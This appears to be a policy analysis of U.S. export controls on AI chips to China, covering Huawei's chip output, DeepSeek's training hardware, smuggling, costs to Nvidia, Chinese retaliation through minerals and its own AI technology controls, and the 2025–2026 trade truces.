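Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to increase the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

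Even so, Epoch AI forecasts that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028. The gap is the product of how much more usable memory Nvidia has and how much more computing it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China closes most of the memory gap over those two years, but Nvidia's processors improve so much that the overall gap only halves.

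**Yields** are harder to pin down because neither Huawei nor SMIC, the company that makes most of its chips, publishes them. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, about double the share a year earlier. Huawei's designs offer another clue. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Defects fall at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If 40% of the larger dies worked, the same rate of defects would leave this share of the smaller ones intact:

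0.40^(400 ÷ 665) ≈ 0.58, or 58%

Huawei gets more working dies this way, but each has less room for circuits. SMIC can't make up for the lost area by packing transistors more tightly, because it has no extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. At 8-bit precision, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022.

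All this makes Chinese computing more expensive, though how much depends on the task. Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the better version of the Ascend 950, but the two may be about equal in memory speed per dollar. Running finished models depends mostly on memory speed, so the controls raise the cost of training in China much more than the cost of running models there.

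### Whether China could catch up sooner

Huawei's best response is to connect more chips, which Epoch AI considers the area where it is most competitive. Huawei plans to ship systems that link up to 8,192 processors, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But data in such a large system has to pass through several layers of switches, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how often its chips wait for data.

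Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, which would increase density without better lithography. The first Ascend chip made this way should arrive in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's version. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

Forecasts like these deserve some caution. Few American officials expected SMIC to make the seven-nanometer phone chip that Huawei introduced in 2023. Some claims on the other side are exaggerated too. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. By Epoch AI's later figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's output this year.

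The third premise, that the controls slow a rival's AI and chip industry, looks sound until about 2028, and probably until 2030. After that, it depends on how well Huawei's stacked chips work and how fast China develops its own lithography machines. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had dropped plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China. This suggests that the American limits on computing still constrain Chinese chip companies, although a Huawei executive said in 2025 that the companies had largely overcome them, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

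### What DeepSeek shows

Critics and supporters of the controls both cite DeepSeek, and each side is right about a different stage of the company's work. Critics say it proves that the controls failed, because a Chinese company built excellent models despite them. Supporters reply that it built those models on American chips.

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then improves the model's answers and involves generating a lot of text. Finally, the company runs the finished model for its users. Huawei's Ascend chips are much better suited to the later stages. Cunningham estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 processor takes three to five Ascend chips for serving users, but eight to ten for large training runs.

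Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 conflict:

- Tom's Hardware described the model as trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.
- Huawei claimed less. It said its chips had done part of the training of V4 Flash, the smaller version, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.
- An unnamed senior U.S. official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* notes that Reuters couldn't learn how the official knew.

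The last two accounts could both be true if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Huawei's for some of the later work. That would fit its experience with an earlier model, R2, which it tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Part of the problem is software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

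Huawei's success at serving users is much better documented. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, during a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

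These speeds are impressive partly because the chips had little new text to process. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that the average request contained about 98,400 tokens, but the system already had saved results for 97.2% of them. That left around 2,800 tokens per request. The same article quotes Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute, as saying that moving this work to domestic chips could free high-end processors for developing the next generation of models. In practice, that would mean using Ascend chips to answer users' questions so that more of the scarce Nvidia chips are available for training.

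LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese food delivery company Meituan, is now a better test of training on Chinese hardware than DeepSeek. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to repeat any part of the run. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. The model is competent but well behind the leading models.

Cunningham also estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950s and about five on 50,000 Nvidia GB300s. The final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's computing. If the experiments slow down in the same proportion, the full project would take about 245 days on the Huawei cluster and 25 on Nvidia's. A developer with only Chinese chips can still build such a model but can test far fewer ideas in a year.

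### How diversion changes the balance

SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that China has between 750,000 restricted Nvidia chips, if all are Blackwells, and 1.1 million, if all are H100s. Because each Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s, that is about 1.1 million to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the comparison. The diverted chips equal only 5% to 8% of the computing power Nvidia is producing this year, far too little to give China parity. But they may add more to China's supply than a year of Huawei's production, and they are better suited to training than Huawei's chips.

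A single developer doesn't need a large share of the national total. Cunningham estimates that 5,000 GB300s could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 50 days. At roughly $40,000 each, Epoch AI's price for a similar chip, they would cost $200 million, not much more than the value of the chips in the Texas smuggling case. Stopping half the smuggling would probably hurt smaller Chinese companies more than the best-connected ones.

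Smuggled high-bandwidth memory matters less. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much as Chinese factories could supply to the company in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Chinese military use of American chips

The Chinese military has bought American AI chips. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in public military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them American designs. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and universities had continued to buy restricted Nvidia chips in small batches. One army unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and one H100.

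In October 2025, Reuters described military tenders and patents involving DeepSeek's models and Nvidia's chips. Reuters couldn't determine whether the buyers had acquired the chips before the controls took effect. An analyst told Reuters that more contractors were advertising that they used only Chinese hardware.

These numbers are tiny, but a secret program would not publish its purchases, so they don't establish how much American hardware the military uses. The records show that Chinese military researchers liked to use American chips when they could get them, but not that the military needs them. Jensen Huang has argued in Nvidia's defense that it can do without them.

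### How much computing military AI needs

Many military uses of AI need very little computing. A drone that recognizes vehicles runs a small model on a chip it can carry. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted one of Meta's open models, with 13 billion parameters, to answer questions about intelligence and operations. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take:

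6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

One chip like the one in the first section's example could do that in under three hours, and no export control could keep a major military from getting one.

Simulating nuclear weapons takes a supercomputer. By the time the controls began in 2022, China had reportedly built two of the world's fastest with processors of its own design, so a shortage of Nvidia chips would not have stopped these simulations.

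The fifth premise is most plausible for cyber operations. An attacker could run thousands of copies of a capable model, each looking for weaknesses in a different network, and a defender could use as many copies to find and repair those weaknesses first. Parrack argues that a nine-to-one advantage would let the United States field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Both the number of copies and the quality of the model matter. However, a defender has to protect every important network, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired network.

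For all of these uses, a serious objection is that a government can give its military first claim on scarce chips, which would leave civilian companies to bear nearly all of the shortage. Just 1% of Huawei's 2026 output would be 8,800 H100-equivalents, over four times the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3.

Supporters of the controls argue that modern militaries depend on civilian AI, so if the controls make the next DeepSeek model worse or later, the Chinese military also gets a worse or later model to adapt. That is plausible, but a delay of three to nine months is short compared with the years most militaries take to put a new system into service. The delay would matter much more if AI advanced so fast that models a few months apart had very different capabilities. BIS's military argument for the controls is strongest for the largest models and weakest for ordinary battlefield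 equipment.

### What would have happened without the controls

China would probably trail the United States in AI computing even without U.S. export controls, because its companies spend far less. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at 15% to 20% of the American level and projects that its capital spending will reach $139 billion in 2026. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese labs' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

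These figures allow a crude division of the computing gap. If China spends about a sixth as much and got the same computing for its money, the United States would have six times the computing. Parrack's estimate is nine:

9 ÷ 6 = 1.5

On this reckoning, the controls account for a factor of 1.5 and lower spending for the rest. With the earlier assumptions about growth and better methods, a factor of 1.5 is worth about two months:

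log(1.5) ÷ log(9.9) ≈ 0.18 years

Two months is probably too low. The controls also reduce spending, since a company can't spend on chips that nobody will sell it, and investors may avoid a developer that can't get hardware. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. By July 2026, though, DeepSeek was raising money from outside institutions for the first time, so money may have become a limit too. The calculation also compares one year's spending with a stock of chips that companies bought over several years.

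China's own industrial policy causes some of its present chip shortage. Chinese companies bought large numbers of the weak H20 in 2024, which suggests they would have bought far more of the better chips if they could. But since 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200. Beijing might have been less eager to reject American chips if Washington had not first shown that it could cut them off.

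Research on how Chinese companies adapt leaves it unclear how much the controls slow them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) uses Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model to argue that efficient methods had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. The paper shows that Tencent got good results from the H20. To estimate how much the controls held Tencent back, a researcher would also need to know what its engineers would have built with H100s.

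The effect of the controls is clearest in chip manufacturing. SMIC had ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML before the Dutch government let the export license lapse in 2019. SMIC could afford the machine, and no Chinese company could offer a substitute. Without American pressure, SMIC would probably have had it by 2019 or 2020. SMIC might still have needed years to master the machine, as Intel did, and China had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before the controls. But SMIC would not have had to spend the first half of the 2020s printing its finest patterns in several passes with older machines. The evidence that equipment controls slow a rival's chip industry is therefore stronger than the evidence, from the gap between AI models, that chip controls slow its AI.

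## What the controls cost and how China has answered

Some critics agree that the controls slow China but still consider them a mistake. They argue that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research, that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that Beijing will retaliate by withholding materials other countries need. If these critics are right, the controls could eventually defeat their own purpose.

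### What American suppliers lost

The most careful estimate of the cost comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study of American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, the suppliers' shares returned 2.5% less in the 20 days after an announcement than a standard financial model would predict from movements in the wider market and the type of company. That took $130 billion off the suppliers' combined market value, an average of $857 million each.

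The suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the government intended, but they struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. An earlier version of the paper, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reported that the suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers the controls did not target, and that the suppliers' profits and employment fell.

The $130 billion reflects what investors expected in the first few weeks rather than actual lost sales. Some investors may have feared further controls that never came.

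The greater worry is a "death spiral", as CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case, in which lower sales lead to less research, weaker products and still lower sales. China accounted for 31.4% of the world's chip purchases in 2022, and American companies had 53.4% of the Chinese market:

0.314 × 0.534 ≈ 0.17

Sales by American companies to Chinese buyers made up about 17% of chip sales worldwide. But CSIS notes that the New York Fed economists found that affected companies kept up their capital spending. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, cites another CSIS study that found no harm to innovation across 30 companies. There is good evidence that suppliers lost sales, but little so far that they cut research as a result.

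Larger cost estimates are often for policies other than the actual controls. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025), for example, modeled the complete loss of the Chinese market and acknowledged that the controls are much more limited.

### Nvidia without China

Nvidia's largest loss from the controls came from the H20, a chip it had designed for China. When the U.S. government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but few buyers who could get an H100 wanted the much weaker H20.

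Nvidia's China sales are now a small part of its business. In the quarter ending in October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of its revenue. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, then said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia still expected revenue to rise to about $130 billion the next quarter.

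The sales Nvidia might have made without controls are much larger. Before the October 2023 rule, China and other affected destinations provided 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. Customers elsewhere now spend about $105 billion a quarter. If China still provided 20% of the total, its share would be:

$105 billion × 20 ÷ 80 ≈ $26 billion a quarter

Nvidia could have earned that much only if its suppliers had been able to make the extra chips. While advanced chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell Microsoft the processors it can't sell to Alibaba, so the controls mostly change who gets them.

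Nvidia isn't short of money for research either. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, and it returned three times as much to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

This reply depends on the AI boom continuing. In *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), Chinese telecom analyst Xiang Ligang says that future orders depend on how much customers earn from the data centers they are building now. If demand elsewhere fell, the loss of sales in China would matter more.

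It also works less well for chipmaking equipment. A Chinese plant that can't buy an American etching machine may buy a Japanese or Chinese one, and the American company doesn't necessarily gain a customer elsewhere. Before the government suspended the Affiliates Rule, Applied Materials expected the rule to cost it $600 million in its 2026 financial year, roughly 2% of annual sales.

### How much China would have done anyway

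China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that in September 2022 Beijing told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

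The national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, allows a rough comparison.

| Fund | Year | Capital (billion yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 | |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | 69% |

If the third fund had grown by 47%, like the second, it would have had about 300 billion yuan. On that basis, the controls of 2022 and 2023 added about 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion, to it. That estimate is probably too low, because the United States had restricted the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE before the second fund opened. Local governments and banks also put large sums into the industry outside these funds.

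Sales of chipmaking equipment in China followed a similar pattern. They more than doubled from $13 billion in 2019 to $30 billion in 2021, then reached $50 billion in 2024, according to the trade association SEMI. Some of the later purchases were stockpiling by companies that expected tighter controls. Naura, China's largest equipment maker, increased its revenue by about 60% in 2021, 52% in 2022 and 50% in 2023. The controls didn't make it grow faster, though they may have helped it keep up that pace as it got bigger.

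The controls probably did more than years of official pressure to change what Chinese companies wanted to buy. Officials had urged them to choose domestic suppliers, but engineers preferred American products because they were better. Liberty Street Economics reports that Chinese companies hit by export controls formed new relationships with local suppliers and also bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls didn't cover.

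CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, describes research which found that Chinese manufacturers responded to controls from 2007 to 2019 with "more high-quality innovations". Those controls were narrower than today's, and companies could often buy a substitute abroad. Economists also have trouble finding a fair comparison group, because controls usually cover a few specialized products.

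Since 2025, Beijing has turned this change in demand into policy. It has discouraged purchases of the H20 and, according to a November 2025 Reuters report, told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

Chinese officials treated the H200 in much the same way. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than the China sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high.

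If the count is right, Beijing is holding back computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. It has evidently decided that a guaranteed market for Chinese chips is worth a serious shortage. Chinese leaders wanted independence before the controls, which gave them a much better reason to make sacrifices for it.

### China's own export controls

China's Export Control Law took effect on December 1, 2020. It brought rules for military, nuclear and dual-use exports under one statute, which also applies to some conduct abroad. Article 48 lets China take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security or interests.

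Beijing has used its controls mainly on minerals, where it has leverage similar to that of the United States and its allies in chipmaking. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and most of its refined germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fiber. It also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that include ingredients for the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles.

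| Foreign measure | Chinese measure | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2023: the Netherlands publishes its lithography rule | July 3: licenses for gallium and germanium | 3 |
| December 2, 2024: U.S. controls on memory and chipmaking tools | December 3: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 1 |
| April 2, 2025: broad U.S. tariffs | April 4: licenses for seven rare earths | 2 |
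| September 29, 2025: Affiliates Rule | October 9: five more rare earths and rules for foreign-made goods | 10 |

The timing leaves little doubt that these measures were responses, but China imposed the April 2025 measure in response to tariffs, so it might have restricted rare earths even without the chip controls. It had already cut off rare earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010.

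The damage varied by material. The U.S. Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, a tiny fraction of the economy. Buyers also found ways around the ban, much as AI chips reach China through Malaysia. In July 2025, Reuters reported unusually large shipments of antimony to the United States from Thailand and Mexico. Rare earths were a bigger problem. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it couldn't get enough magnets.

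The October 2025 rules copied American methods. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Another provision covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare earth technology. Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the material was for advanced chips, the machines that make them, or AI with potential military uses. TSMC and ASML could have needed permission from both the U.S. and Chinese governments to do business with each other.

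China's controls also give other countries a reason to find substitutes. In July 2025, the U.S. Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so China will probably keep much of its leverage in the meantime.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips. Carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the same restrictions to Nexperia on September 29, 2025.

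The next day, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The minister said he was protecting Europe's chip supply from bad management and denied that he was acting for Washington. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption from the coming rule.

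On October 4, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and European carmakers warned of shortages. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, though Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese units continued to dispute supplies.

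The dispute showed allied governments that they could suffer for an American rule they had no part in writing. This helps explain why the Dutch and other European governments opposed to the MATCH Act want control over decisions that expose their companies to retaliation.

### Truces in 2025 and 2026

The first truce, reached in Geneva in May 2025, cut tariffs on both sides, but within weeks American officials accused China of delaying rare earth licenses. BIS then told the main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its approvals and the United States lifted the software requirement.

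The truce reached in South Korea on October 30, 2025, was a more direct trade. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and in return China suspended its October rules for a year, along with its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China kept the rare earth licensing system it had created in April, and the United States kept its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

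In 2026, BIS extended its suspension, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. BIS still issued a new rule in November restricting remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry objected that the rule departed from the leaders' consensus and disrupted "the stability of the global semiconductor industrial chain", Tao and Chi report.

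Of the problems critics raise, Chinese retaliation has had the clearest effect, leading the United States to suspend a control already in force. But it hasn't forced Washington to give up the central chip and equipment controls.

### Beijing's controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China proposed to restrict exports of its own AI technology. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from the ministries of commerce and science, would add 40 entries to China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. China would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licenses for the other 26.

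The ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and AI that generates malicious code. The licensed group includes design technology for AI chips with stacked or closely packaged dies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists tests for large models, including 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments.

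BIS used the same 10²⁶ figure in its rescinded control on model weights. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit, though its training run is estimated at well under 10²⁶ operations. However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, and Kimi K3's developer has published the weights.

Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but companies could get automatic licenses for lower-risk cases, such as installing it on their own foreign cloud. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that automatic licenses would also cover publishing AI technology and sending chip designs abroad for manufacturing. So Beijing doesn't want these controls to stop Chinese designers from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, where American rules allow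 it.

The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft, but one requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of the listed technologies abroad, license them for foreign use, or come under foreign control. This could make it harder for an American company to buy a Chinese AI startup, much as American investment screening limits Chinese purchases of American companies.

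Beijing says the change is routine and does not target any country. A ministry statement quoted in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) gives the aims as preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". The exemptions suggest that China mainly wants to keep valuable technology in the country, since a government trying to retaliate would probably have restricted foreign access to Chinese models too.

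The ministry responded much more angrily four days later, after Washington told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing's basic objection to the chip controls is the same. The objection is less convincing from a government that cites national security for its own list, but both countries use the term broadly.

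### The test of foreign availability

American law once had a direct way to deal with controls that only cost sales. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department could find that an item had "foreign availability" if it met these conditions:

- The restricted country could get the item from a source outside the United States, including its own factories.
- Its quality was comparable to that of the American product.
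- There was enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

Commerce then had to drop the control unless the president decided that doing so would harm national security. In that case, American diplomats had to try to persuade the other suppliers to stop selling. In July 1989, over the Pentagon's objections, Commerce used the test to allow sales of common desktop computers to the Soviet bloc, because companies in several other countries already made similar machines.

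The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) keeps a weaker version of the idea. It states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, but it doesn't require BIS to remove them.

The H20 is a good mid-range chip to test. Huawei sells AI processors in China, which easily meets the first condition. Their quality relative to the H20 is mixed. The Ascend 950 has over three times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), and by Huawei's figures its better version matches the H20's memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes a second. The cheaper version has less than half that speed, and Huawei's software is harder to use. A company running finished models might accept the Ascend as comparable, but one that depends on Nvidia's software might not.

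Chinese chipmakers can't supply enough substitutes for the H20. Huawei couldn't meet Chinese demand in 2026, and most of its chips lacked Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. A control on the H20 therefore still reduces the computing power available in China. Chinese substitutes for the H200 also fall short on quality, since the H200 has about twice the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's Ascend 950.

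The answer could change around the end of the decade if Huawei's output grows as planned. The old test also leaves out how a control affects future supply. A control may pass the test every year while encouraging investment that will eventually make it useless. Officials would need to estimate how much sooner the rival will have its own product because of the control, and the Chinese spending figures show how uncertain that estimate would be.

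### Whether older chips keep China dependent

Supporters of chip sales want to weaken China's incentive to replace American chips with its own. They argue that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's older processors, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

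Advocates of strict controls want to deny Chinese labs computing power and preserve the American lead. They argue that Beijing will pursue independence whatever Washington sells, so each chip sold makes Chinese AI stronger while China builds a replacement.

Much depends on whether an American chip takes a sale from Huawei. An H200 has the computing power of one H100, while Huawei's average chip in 2026 has about 0.59. Suppose China imported the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong:

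- If each one replaced a Huawei chip, China would gain about 250,000 H100-equivalents and Huawei would lose 40% of its sales.
- If none did, China would gain all 600,000 and Huawei would lose nothing.

The second case is much closer to the truth as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes. H200 sales would strengthen Chinese AI now and do little to weaken Huawei. They could hurt Huawei more once it makes more chips than it can sell, but Beijing could then protect the company by refusing imports, as it already does.

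Selling only older chips is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) finds that the performance of Nvidia's data center chips has grown rapidly, so a chip that is a few years old can be far behind. But the size of the gap depends on which older chip the government allows. At 16-bit precision, a B300 does about 17 times as much work as an H20 but only about 2.5 times as much as an H200. A Chinese company with enough electricity could make up most of the gap with the B300 by buying more H200s, so limiting the number of chips matters more than limiting their age.

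Dependence on American suppliers would still give Washington some leverage, because it could threaten to stop supplies. But Washington stopped supplies of the H20 and of chip design software in 2025, and Chinese buyers have no reason to think it won't do so again. A Chinese company may therefore buy Nvidia's chips for difficult training runs and move everything else to Huawei, which gives it the computing power without much of the dependence.

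Nvidia's leaders now seem less willing to fight for the Chinese market. The company has set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Xiang expects Nvidia to face tougher competition in China even if Washington eases the controls, because more developers are adapting their software to Chinese chips.
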